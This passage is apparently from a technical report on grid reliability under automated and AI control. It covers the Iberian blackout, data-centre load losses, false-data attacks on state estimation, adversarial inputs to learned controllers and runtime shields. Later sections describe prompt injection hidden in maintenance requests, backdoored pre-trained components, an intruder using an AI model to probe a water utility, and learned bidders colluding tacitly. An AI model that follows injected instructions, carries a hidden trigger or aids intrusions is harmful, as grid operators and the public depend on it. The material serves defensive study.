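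Power began to oscillate across the grid about half an hour before the blackout. Bialek reports that investigators traced the first episode to the controls of a single renewable plant. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, among other steps. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage.

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 MW. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, records further losses of 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each loss raised the voltage at the plants still running.

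Some plants disconnected while voltage on the Spanish transmission grid was still below its 435-kilovolt limit, because their owners had set the protection to trip at a lower voltage than the rules required the plants to tolerate. Automatic load shedding then made the overvoltage worse, since the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Investigators concluded that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the grid's collapse.

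Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes ENTSO-E's warning that power plants, storage and consumers can all change power flows abruptly, as when solar farms cut output rapidly after prices turn negative. The effect is greater at a fixed power factor. According to ENTSO-E, plants without ramp limits sometimes changed output so fast that the effect was comparable to switching equipment on the grid.

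It is less clear how much price contributed on the day. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists "rapid output reductions" among the causes but does not attribute them to price, and Bialek gives no reason for the 500 MW fall. In an early analysis, the US research institute EPRI (2025) noted a frequency step of about 0.05 Hz at exactly 12:30. It suggested that the start of a new market interval, curtailment or a plant tripping might explain it.

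Neither Bialek nor ENTSO-E's summary of the causes mentions a learned controller. The failures they describe involved conventional plant controls, fixed protection settings and equipment that staff had to switch by hand. A learned controller that cut output quickly when the price fell would have the same effect on voltage.

In Portugal, by comparison, renewable plants above 1 MW help control voltage, and no generators tripped until the disturbance spread from Spain. In October 2025, Spain's system operator began authorising renewable plants to help control voltage too. An inverter running at full output has no capacity left for reactive power, but Bialek notes that most plants usually run below their maximum.

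pv magazine reported that local network companies also had no production data for units below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar, and that several owners of larger plants lacked fault records. These gaps make it hard to detect a synchronised response among small devices, even after the event.

### Common-cause failure

Devices that share a defect can fail together even if they never affect one another. Consider 100 batteries of 10 MW, each with a 2 percent chance of failing when the operator calls on it. If they fail independently, the operator loses 20 MW on average. The chance of losing 100 MW or more is about one in 29,000.

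Now suppose all 100 run the same software version, which has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that stops them in that situation. The average loss is still 20 MW, but the operator loses either nothing or the full 1,000 MW. A faulty update, a bad price feed or an attack on the vendor could also stop all 100 at once. An N−1 study that treats the fleet as 100 separate elements would cover a loss of only 10 MW.

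Reliability engineers often describe such cases with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes affecting all the units. If each of n units fails with probability p, the probability that they all fail is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

For two batteries with p = 0.02, independence gives a probability of 0.0004. With β = 0.1, the probability is about 0.0023, nearly six times as high. For 100 batteries, the second term is almost zero, so the probability is 0.002, and adding more identical batteries would not reduce it.

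The formula assumes that every shared cause stops the whole fleet, although a fault may affect only some of it. β is also hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare. A fleet's record of broken fans and blown fuses is little help in predicting whether its software will fail at a combination of price, temperature and voltage that it has never run in before. For a fault in identical software, β could be close to 1.

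### Data centres in Virginia

A setting shared by many data centres can remove a large amount of demand from the grid at once. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid on July 10, 2024. The event began when a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection cleared every fault correctly.

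Many of the data centres used a scheme that counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, it typically transfers the building to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that point and stayed off for hours.

Both rules make sense on their own. Reconnecting a line restores service quickly if the fault was brief, and disconnecting from the grid after repeated voltage dips protects computers. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the two rules.

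Frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz because the eastern grid is very large. If the Texas grid were at its critical inertia level, losing the same amount of demand would initially raise frequency by almost 0.5 Hz a second. In Virginia, voltage was more of a problem than frequency, rising to 7 percent above nominal before operators brought it down.

The data centres in NERC's account followed fixed rules, not a learned controller, and the mechanism was the same whether or not their computers were running AI. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry copied designs from campus to campus, so "correlated design produced correlated tripping". In terms of the beta factor, copying raised β without making any single building less reliable.

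A similar event happened in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. PJM reported that a line fault in Northern Virginia caused 2,970 MW of data-centre load to switch to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised voltage, a second signal that led another group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of load, to disconnect. Total demand in PJM fell by nearly 3,800 MW. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand to within its limits in nine minutes.

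NERC issued its first alert on large loads in September 2025. Responses to the alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for these loads, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. In May 2026, NERC issued a higher-level alert with seven "essential actions" that are not legally binding. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large loads were dropping or oscillating within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

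Savalia says that keeping data centres connected through voltage dips would involve new firmware, fault recorders and tests with the computers running, and that some sites would need design changes that take years. He also wants utilities to publish how they reconnect lines, so that data centres can choose compatible settings. The first phase of NERC's mandatory standards, which FERC ordered in July 2026, will not set minimum requirements for staying connected. PJM expects those in 2027, and PJM (2026) proposed its own rules to FERC in November.

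### Learned bidders and higher prices

Bidding programs can also raise prices together without a shared defect or an instruction to coordinate. When supply is tight, a single program may be able to raise prices alone. Suppose two sellers each have 100 MW of capacity and produce at $20 per MWh, demand is 150 MW and the price cap is $5,000 per MWh. A seller that offers at the cap will still sell at least 50 MW, because its rival cannot meet all the demand, so it makes a profit of at least $249,000 an hour whatever the rival does. A program that learns by trial and error in this market could easily discover that strategy.

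Coordination matters when either seller could meet demand alone. Suppose demand is 90 MW and each seller can offer at $50 or $60. The seller with the lower offer supplies everything, and if the offers are equal, the two sellers split the sales.

| Offers | Hourly profit |
|---|---|
| Both at $60 | $1,800 each |
| One at $50, one at $60 | $2,700 for the cheaper seller, nothing for the other |
| Both at $50 | $1,350 each |

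In a single hour, each seller earns more by offering at $50. If they meet every hour, a seller may keep its price high because it expects a price cut to trigger retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion. If one price cut leads the rival to offer at $50 from then on, staying at $60 pays when

1,800/(1 − γ) ≥ 2,700 + 1,350γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor on later profits. The condition holds when γ is at least two-thirds, and reinforcement-learning bidders often use values close to 1.

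This example shows that coordination can be profitable, but programs may not learn to coordinate. To learn, a program has to observe its rivals' offers or the resulting prices, and try price cuts often enough to discover that rivals retaliate. Changes in demand and fuel costs make retaliation harder to recognise.

More sellers also make coordination harder. If every seller could meet all the demand, γ would have to be at least 0.963 with ten sellers and 0.993 with fifty. That objection is weaker if the fifty sellers buy their bidding software from a few vendors, because there may then be far fewer independent decision-makers.

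Chen and colleagues used PJM data to train a bidder whose speculative component received a reward for real-time sales and a penalty for capacity committed a day ahead. They describe this as an incentive to withhold capacity from the day-ahead market, although the plant still offered that capacity in real time.

The test used recorded prices, which did not change in response to the bidder's offers. The bidder therefore could not learn to collude, and the test could not measure its effect on the market. If fifty such 100 MW plants each moved half their capacity from the day-ahead market to the real-time market, day-ahead supply would fall by 2,500 MW. If the day-ahead price rises by $0.05 per MWh for each MW removed (b = 0.05), it would rise by $125 per MWh. The extra real-time supply would tend to lower the real-time price, so the move might not earn the expected profit.

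High offers alone would not reveal collusion, because they can also reflect uncertainty about prices. A more direct test would be to run the software in a simulated market, make one rival cut its price, and see whether the software retaliates and later returns to the higher price.

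## False data and attacks on automated controllers

Most of the failures described so far did not require an attacker, but an attacker has four main ways to cause one in a system run by an automated controller. Falsified measurements can make a working controller respond to grid conditions that do not exist. Corrupted training data can build errors into a model before it enters service. A tampered update or component can arrive through the vendor's software supply chain. An intruder can also use engineers' remote maintenance access to change settings or stop devices without deceiving the controller.

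An extreme event leaves less margin to absorb these errors. Suppose the meters on a line read 5 percent too low, and a controller acts when loading reaches 95 percent of the limit. On a mild day the line carries 60 percent of its limit, the meters show 57 percent, and doing nothing is correct either way. On the hottest evening of the year, the controller stays idle until the true flow reaches 100 percent. Operators also have less time to work out which readings to believe. In the Texas emergency of September 2023, they had to decide that their reserve readings were wrong while frequency was falling.

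### How grid software tests its measurements

Control-room software combines thousands of meter readings into one estimate of the grid's state, meaning the size and timing of the voltage at each substation. In the simplified linear version, the readings z depend on the state x through

z = Hx + e

where H describes the grid's layout and the properties of its lines, and e is meter error. A grid has more meters than state variables, so the software looks for the state that fits the readings best:

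x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to accurate meters. The software then calculates what each meter should read if x̂ is correct. It raises an alarm when the overall mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

If three equally accurate meters measure the same flow, each with a typical error of 1 MW, the best estimate is the average of their readings. An alarm threshold of 2.45 MW then produces a false alarm about 5 percent of the time.

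| Situation | Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Mismatch (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meters honest | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 1.4 |
| One meter 30 MW too low | 70, 101, 99 | 90 | 24.5 |
| All meters 30 MW too low | 70, 71, 69 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Two meters 30 MW too low | 70, 71, 99 | 80 | 23.3 |

The test easily detects one false meter reading but misses three that are wrong by the same amount, because it checks only whether the readings agree with one another.

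Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same weakness exists on a whole grid. If the false readings add Hc to the true ones, the estimated state shifts by c, and the mismatch becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The false readings describe a grid that could physically exist. In a simulated 300-node grid with 1,122 meters, changing 10 meters was enough in most cases to give one state variable a chosen false value. The control room would then run its simulations of lost lines from the wrong starting point, and could conclude that the grid would survive a failure when it would not.

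Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs information about the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and must alter the readings before the software uses them. Their proof covers only the linear model. In the nonlinear equations, the attacker's changes no longer cancel exactly, so large changes are more likely to trigger an alarm.

### Protected meters, independent measurements and physical checks

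Operators can prevent undetectable attacks without protecting every meter. Such an attack has to leave the protected meters' readings unchanged, so none is possible if those meters are enough to calculate the grid's whole state. On the 300-node grid, that would take about 300 well-chosen meters, or 27 percent of the total.

The software also needs information on which meters are protected. In the last row of the table, the only correct reading is the one furthest from the average. A common procedure, which removes the reading with the largest mismatch, would discard it.

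Independent measurements help if an attacker cannot reach them through the same network. Phasor measurement units, which record the timing of the voltage directly, add redundancy that the older meters lack, but they offer little extra protection if they send their data through a compromised network.

Physical limits provide another check. The 8 MW, 32 MWh battery from the bidding example can lose at most 2.3 percentage points of charge in five minutes, so a reading that falls from 80 to 60 percent in that time must be wrong. A false reading that drifts by two points every five minutes would pass this check and be wrong by 20 points after 50 minutes. To catch it, the software has to compare the reported charge with the energy the battery has bought and sold.

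A more active test makes a small, known change to a device's settings and checks the measurements for its effect. Replayed or invented data will not contain the expected response unless the attacker can predict it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies this idea to fleets of small generators and batteries that an owner runs as one plant. A learned controller sets the size and timing of each change. Its reward rises with the detector's confidence in identifying the change, and falls with the square of the disturbance to voltage and power. This penalty matters in an extreme event, when the grid has little room for deliberate disturbances.

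### Small changes to a learned controller's inputs

A learned controller adds its own weakness, because a small change in its input can cause a large change in its action. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. They simulated an attacker that could not see inside the controller but could observe its inputs, submit slightly altered versions and see how the output changed. The attacker then altered the real inputs by up to 5 percent, in the direction that distorted the action most.

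The table shows average penalties for voltage control on a 39-node grid over 200 test cases. Lower is better. The model-based controller planned its actions with an approximate physical model of the grid, and the other two were trained by reinforcement learning.

| Controller | No interference | Random noise | Crafted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
| PPO | 2.91 | 1.72 | 15.44 |
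| A2C | 1.42 | 2.22 | 8.21 |

The learned controllers' penalties rose more than fivefold, while the model-based controller's rose 73 percent. The averages are noisy, since PPO appeared to improve when the researchers added random errors. On a smaller grid, false data led a battery to charge at peak load, which overloaded a line for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a controller that switched lines in the Grid2Op simulator. The attack cut its reward by more than 75 percent and its average survival time from 17.9 steps to 4.9. Even 17.9 steps is only about 90 minutes, so the controller was already fragile without an attack.

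A stronger controller coped better in a later test. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) ran it on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid for 35 periods of up to 28 days. Its survival time and total reward usually stayed above 90 percent of normal, both with random errors and missing values and with crafted changes of up to 10 percent at every step. The 10 percent limit came from earlier work suggesting that state estimation cannot detect changes that small. The crafted changes altered fewer than two decisions in every 1,000.

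The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chose when to interfere. It altered about 53 decisions in every 1,000, yet survival time and reward fell below 30 percent of normal. Timing matters because a wrong action does most harm when the grid is already close to its limits. However, this attacker could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check might catch. The result is therefore better evidence about badly timed data failures than about hidden attacks.

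Developers can include such attacks in training. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) simulated a 123-node local network with 20 solar systems and gave the attacker full access to the controller's internal calculations. Over 50 simulated days, voltage violations rose from 650 without an attack to 5,437 with one. After training that included the same kind of attack, there were none.

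That defence worked against an attack of the size and type used in its training. A controller trained only on a weaker, single-step attack had 257 violations when tested against the stronger one. The stronger attack was also unusually large. It could shift voltage readings by 10 percent of the nominal value, twice the deviation the network allows, so comparing the readings with those from neighbouring meters might expose it.

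The original controller's reward was a poor measure of how dangerous each attack was. The weaker attack reduced the reward more than the stronger one did but caused fewer violations (3,000 versus 5,437), so a developer who tracked only the reward would have prepared for the less dangerous attack.

Keeping the controller's design secret offers limited protection, because an attacker may be able to develop an attack on a substitute controller and then use it on the real one. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Fan and colleagues in which attacks built for one learning algorithm also worked against others.

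### Instructions hidden in documents

Language-model assistants can receive false inputs as text. A language model processes the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in a document, email or web page that the assistant will read, a technique called prompt injection.

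An attacker could hide an instruction in a maintenance request so that the AI assistant summarising requests for a control room leaves out a conflict with another outage. The operator could then approve two outages that the grid cannot withstand together, even though every meter reading is correct. The original request may also look normal to a person. The attack is more likely to succeed in an emergency, when staff have less time to read the original requests.

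Developers filter out suspicious text and train models to ignore such instructions, but neither method always works. Limiting what the assistant can do gives more reliable protection. An assistant that can search procedures but not send commands or change records might still mislead its user, but it cannot operate a switch. The control room can test any switching action it recommends in the ordinary grid simulation, using data that did not pass through the assistant.

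### Corrupted training data and software

Attacks on training data could do the most damage in extreme conditions, because the model has few examples of them. A year of hourly demand data with one three-day storm contains 72 storm records. Lowering 36 of them by 10,000 MW reduces the average storm demand in the data by 5,000 MW. Spreading the same 36 changes across the rest of the year would reduce average demand in those hours by about 41 MW. A forecasting model trained on the altered storm data could remain accurate for months and then fail in the next storm.

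Developers can make it harder to falsify data by keeping protected copies of past data and comparing recorded demand with separate records of generation and imports. Removing all unusual values would be a mistake because storms also produce them.

A model may also include components that another company trained. An attacker could train such a component to behave normally except when it receives a particular input, and ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this. The EU's AI Act mentions both training data and pre-trained components as targets that need protection.

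A tampered update raises the same common-cause risk as a faulty one. Digital signatures let a device check that an update came unaltered from the vendor. They do not help if an attacker controls the vendor's signing process, or if the device's owner has left the check switched off.

### The attack on Polish energy plants in December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck wind and solar farms across Poland and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, described the attacks as purely destructive in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. It disclosed the attack on the smaller heat plant in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

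| Target | What the attackers reached | What they damaged or stopped | What stayed in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Substations connecting the farms to the grid | Remote-control units and communication devices; in some cases protection relays and operator computers | Electricity generation |
| Large heat plant serving nearly 500,000 customers | Privileged accounts across the company's computer network | Data on some server disks; security software halted the file-wiping program on more than 100 machines | No interruption of heat reported |
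| Smaller heat plant serving about 50,000 residents | Industrial controllers and the plant's control software | Steam turbine and water treatment, briefly; several network devices | Heat and electricity supply to customers |

Network companies lost remote monitoring and control of the farms, but the Polish grid remained stable. CERT Polska says the attackers' access created a risk of disruption to generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at that time. That assessment might not hold for a larger group of plants or for a grid already short of reserves.

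The attackers relied on ordinary weaknesses. Each farm had an internet-facing login that did not require a second form of identification, and many devices still used default passwords. On some remote-control units, the attackers installed a corrupted version of the firmware, the basic software a device needs to run. Some of these units could check the firmware's signature, but nobody had turned the check on. Turning it on might not have been enough, because the feature had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version. Where operator computers had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to log in and the machines survived.

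The attackers reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm, through a private cellular network that a local grid company used to communicate with its equipment. The network's settings allowed any connected device to contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and found the same settings at other Polish organisations.

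Plant staff first blamed maintenance contractors. They began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, and kept the outage short by reloading backups of the controllers' programs. Reloading the programs also erased logs that investigators could have used.

Neither report names an AI system as a target. The attackers damaged conventional equipment, but AI software that relied on it would also have lost its measurements or its means of control. A forecasting or dispatch program that treated missing readings as zero output could have called for replacement power while the farms were still generating.

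### How AI changes the threat

AI may have played a small part in the wider Polish attack. On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe files at a manufacturing company, using a script that CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote. The script overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but ran more slowly than overwriting the whole file would have.

AI did much more of the work in an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that in January 2026 an intruder used Anthropic's Claude to explore the utility's office network. Without being told to look for industrial equipment, the model identified a server linking the office network to the control systems as important. It then tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos, which sells security services for industrial systems, found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls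 and saw no new industrial attack methods. The main change was speed, since the model took a few hours to identify a target that would take a person considerably longer to find.

Controlled tests suggest that AI models have greater ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its industrial skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate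 network in six of ten attempts.

These simulations used small networks with no active defenders, where the attacker already had access. AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms. In Poland, security software stopped the wiping program at the large heat plant, and a password change saved some computers. Three successes in ten attempts on an undefended network therefore does not mean a 30 percent chance of shutting down a real plant.

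Progress has nevertheless been fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that recent gains match long-term trends instead of marking a sudden jump. Its example is a software-engineering test, so AISI's results are more relevant to hacking, but few of AISI's tasks were long enough to measure the newest models well.

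Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders limited time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models anyone can download trailed the leading ones by four to seven months in AISI's comparison. With the same lag, they would match the spring 2026 results by about the end of the year, but AISI cautions that the earlier gap does not predict whether they will repeat those gains.

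The better-supported concern for grids is that AI lets more people exploit familiar weaknesses, at more sites and in less time. There is much weaker evidence that AI could cause a blackout by itself, which would also require getting past defenders and disrupting enough equipment at once. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they still have to install the fixes at remote substations. In Poland, the attackers began scanning the private cellular network 11 days before they struck. An attacker who needs only hours to do this gives the owner far less time to notice.

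## Runtime checks and backup controllers

A learned controller that performs well on average can still output a dangerous action in conditions that were rare in its training. Engineers can guard against this with a shield, a runtime check that blocks or corrects any action that would break an operating limit before it takes effect. They can also add a backup controller, which is simpler and well understood, to take over when the learned one is no longer trustworthy.

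Military aircraft already use runtime checks with backup controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before software rolled its wings level and pulled it up. The software needed to predict only the aircraft's path, not the pilot's actions.

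That separation is useful on a power grid too. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), operators may be unable to verify every new controller for thousands of small solar and battery systems, and manufacturers may refuse to disclose how their controllers work. A shield needs a model of the grid, not of the controller, so engineers do not have to verify the shield again after each controller update.

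### One control step

Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and is now carrying 92 MW. A battery at its sending end is idle, and any power it discharges will flow down the line. The learned controller proposes to discharge 10 MW. A physical model of the grid predicts that the line would then carry 102 MW.

The shield compares this prediction with the limit. It can reject the proposal, and then the controller submits its next choice or the battery stays idle. It can also correct the proposal to 8 MW, which loads the line to exactly 100 MW. If no acceptable action exists, or the measurements are too old to support a prediction, the backup controller takes over. Afterwards, the system compares the measured flow with the predicted flow to help check whether the model is still accurate.

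### Rejection, projection and barrier functions

The simplest shield rejects actions after a forward simulation. If f(s, a) is the state that the model predicts after action a in state s, and ρ is line loading as before, the shield rejects a when

max ρ(f(s, a)) > 1

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a controller that works in a similar way. When a line exceeds 90 percent of its limit, the controller ranks its switching actions and simulates them in order. It carries out the first one that brings every line below 90 percent, and does nothing if none succeeds. Doing nothing is not always safe, because it can leave a line overloaded. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that simulating more actions improves the chance of finding a safe one but takes longer.

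Projection replaces an unsafe action a with the nearest action a′ that the model predicts will stay within limits:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to the operating limits

Suppose two solar farms propose to export 4 MW and 3 MW. Each megawatt from the first raises the voltage at the end of the line by 0.8 percent, and each megawatt from the second raises it by 0.4 percent. Together they would raise it by 4.4 percent, above the 4 percent limit. Projection picks the allowed exports nearest to the proposal, which are 3.6 MW and 2.8 MW, but the nearest exports do not always waste the least power. Here they waste 0.6 MW, while cutting only the first farm's export would have wasted 0.5 MW.

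*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) uses projection to keep voltages within limits. It predicts the voltages with a model trained on past measurements, so it does not need a map of the network. But a shield that contains a learned model can suffer from distribution shift, just like the controller it checks.

A control barrier function also limits how fast the system may approach a limit. Let h be the remaining margin, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. The shield allows an action only if

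h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. At 92 percent loading the margin is 8 percentage points. With γ = 0.5, at least 4 points must remain after the next step, so loading may not exceed 96 percent. The battery in the example may therefore discharge only 4 MW. The following steps may go no higher than 98 and then 99 percent, so the line approaches its limit without crossing it.

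A smaller γ leaves more time to respond but blocks more useful actions. With γ = 0.1, loading could rise to only 92.8 percent at the next step. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the line to stay within its limit, as in the rejection rule. If a line is already at 104 percent, h is −4, and γ = 0.5 requires loading to fall to 102 percent or less at the next step. Many designs combine this condition with projection and make the smallest correction that satisfies it.

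The condition guarantees safety only if every permitted state has at least one available action that satisfies it. This is easiest to ensure for a quantity that one device controls directly. For example, *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that a barrier filter keeps an inverter's current below its maximum at all times in the model. A line's loading also depends on customers and power stations, so the line's margin does not automatically qualify as a barrier function.

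### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the system until a decision module transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do everything the learned controller does. The backup could earn less or hold voltage less precisely, as long as it keeps the system within its limits.

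Control has to pass to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore call a state recoverable only if the backup could take over at that moment and keep the system safe from then on.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, and the backup was a droop controller, which adjusts output in proportion to a measured deviation. With only the solar inverter connected, the neural network brought voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the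 backup.

Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicted the value of a barrier function h after the proposed action. It switched to the backup if

h(predicted) − λ ≤ 0

where λ is the largest possible error in the prediction. It also switched if the system might leave the range of conditions for which λ was valid.

To test the switch, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over after an average of 127.4 steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded its limit at an average of 130.2 steps. The module never switched to the backup in the runs that measured the neural network's ordinary performance, so it did not reduce performance there.

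The neural network ran on a computer elsewhere, and its actions arrived one step late. The decision module ran inside the simulator and checked each late action against the current state, so the delay did not disable the check. Control returned to the neural network only when

h ≥ mη|dh/dt|

where η is the length of a step. At its current rate of change, the margin then had to last at least m steps, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

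A Simplex system can use its learned controller only within the region from which engineers have proved that the backup can recover. If that region is small, the backup will run much of the time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by switching among several backups according to the situation. They developed the method for mobile robots. They also note that filters which correct each action can cause chattering (rapid alternation between commands), which on a grid could wear out switches.

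### Unfamiliar inputs, old data and false alarms

A shield or decision module needs accurate information about the current state. Engineers can add other triggers that activate the backup when that information is unreliable or when conditions differ too much from those in the training data.

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure how far they lie from the training data, allowing for how the inputs usually vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D does this:

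D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x is the current set of inputs, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary and correlate. Suppose winter temperature and demand have a correlation of −0.8, because colder days bring higher demand. If temperature is two standard deviations below average and demand is two above, D² is 4.4. If demand is also two below, D² is 40. Checking each input separately would miss the difference. Severe cold with closed offices, as during Winter Storm Fern, is a milder example of an unusual combination.

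Old data are easier to detect if every measurement has a reliable time stamp. If the flow on a line can rise by at most 2 MW a minute and a reading of 92 MW is four minutes old, the flow could now be as high as 100 MW. The shield can add 2 MW to the reading for each minute of its age and switch to the backup when the total reaches the limit. A time stamp does not help if a faulty sensor keeps sending the same value with a new time, so the software also has to check for readings that stay constant when neighbouring ones change.

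It is another warning when a measurement disagrees with an earlier prediction. If the model predicted 96 percent loading and the meter shows 99 percent, the model or the meter could be wrong. The shield can keep an extra three percentage points of margin until engineers find the cause, or it can hand control to a backup controller that does not depend on the model.

All these triggers can produce false alarms. In the two-input example, a D² threshold of 9.2 flags 1 percent of ordinary cases if the inputs follow a bell curve. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that is about three false alarms a day. If one step in 1,000 were dangerous and the detector caught 95 percent of those, fewer than 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

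Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the switch to the backup controller. In Damare and colleagues' microgrid, a delay of three steps could have been too long. A false alarm does little harm when the backup performs nearly as well as the learned controller, so improving the backup may help more than refining the detector.

Extreme events make this choice harder because their inputs are unfamiliar almost by definition. The detector tends to switch to the backup in the hours when good control is most valuable, so engineers have to test the backup in those conditions as well. If thousands of batteries use the same detector and threshold, they could all switch at once and cause a sudden change in power.

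### Malik's shield experiments

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if a line would exceed its limit. The table gives averages for runs of up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours, on the 14-substation grid.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading |
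|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions, 30 runs | Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 92% |
| | Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 89% |
| | Random actions, with shield | 102.1 | 96% |
| Line outages, 20 runs | Learned, no shield | 50.35 | 121% |
| | Learned, with shield | 158.0 | 114% |
| | Two-level, with shield | 200.0 | 85% |

In the outage test, the shield roughly tripled survival time. The gain in ordinary conditions is less certain, because Malik does not report how much the runs varied. If survival times had a standard deviation of 60 steps, a difference of 23.3 steps between two sets of 30 runs would be only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

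The two-level controller, which chooses from a short list of high-level switching goals, survived every outage run. Its shield intervened 0.25 times per run, compared with 23.6 times for the ordinary learned controller, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller rather than the shield. Malik does not report an outage test of the two-level controller without a shield, which would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

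The paper describes the shield inconsistently. In the main text, the shield's threshold is 100 percent loading and it searches for the nearest safe action. In the appendix, the threshold is 98 percent and the shield does nothing whenever it rejects a proposal. According to the appendix, the controller could only disconnect single lines or do nothing, so it had few ways to relieve an overload.

Malik also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. The paper gives this grid 59 lines and 37 loads in one place and 118 nodes in another. All four versions, including those without a shield, survived the full 200 steps, so the test does not show that the shield improved survival. The test apparently used only five runs, the paper's default. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its two figures. Its results are best treated as preliminary.

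### A larger test on a distribution network

*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, November 2026) reports a more extensive test on a simulated local network of 123 nodes, in which three electronic links moved power between lines to even out the load. Learned controllers proposed new settings every three minutes. A separate learned classifier checked whether the combined settings were safe, and if they were not, a second set of learned controllers supplied an alternative.

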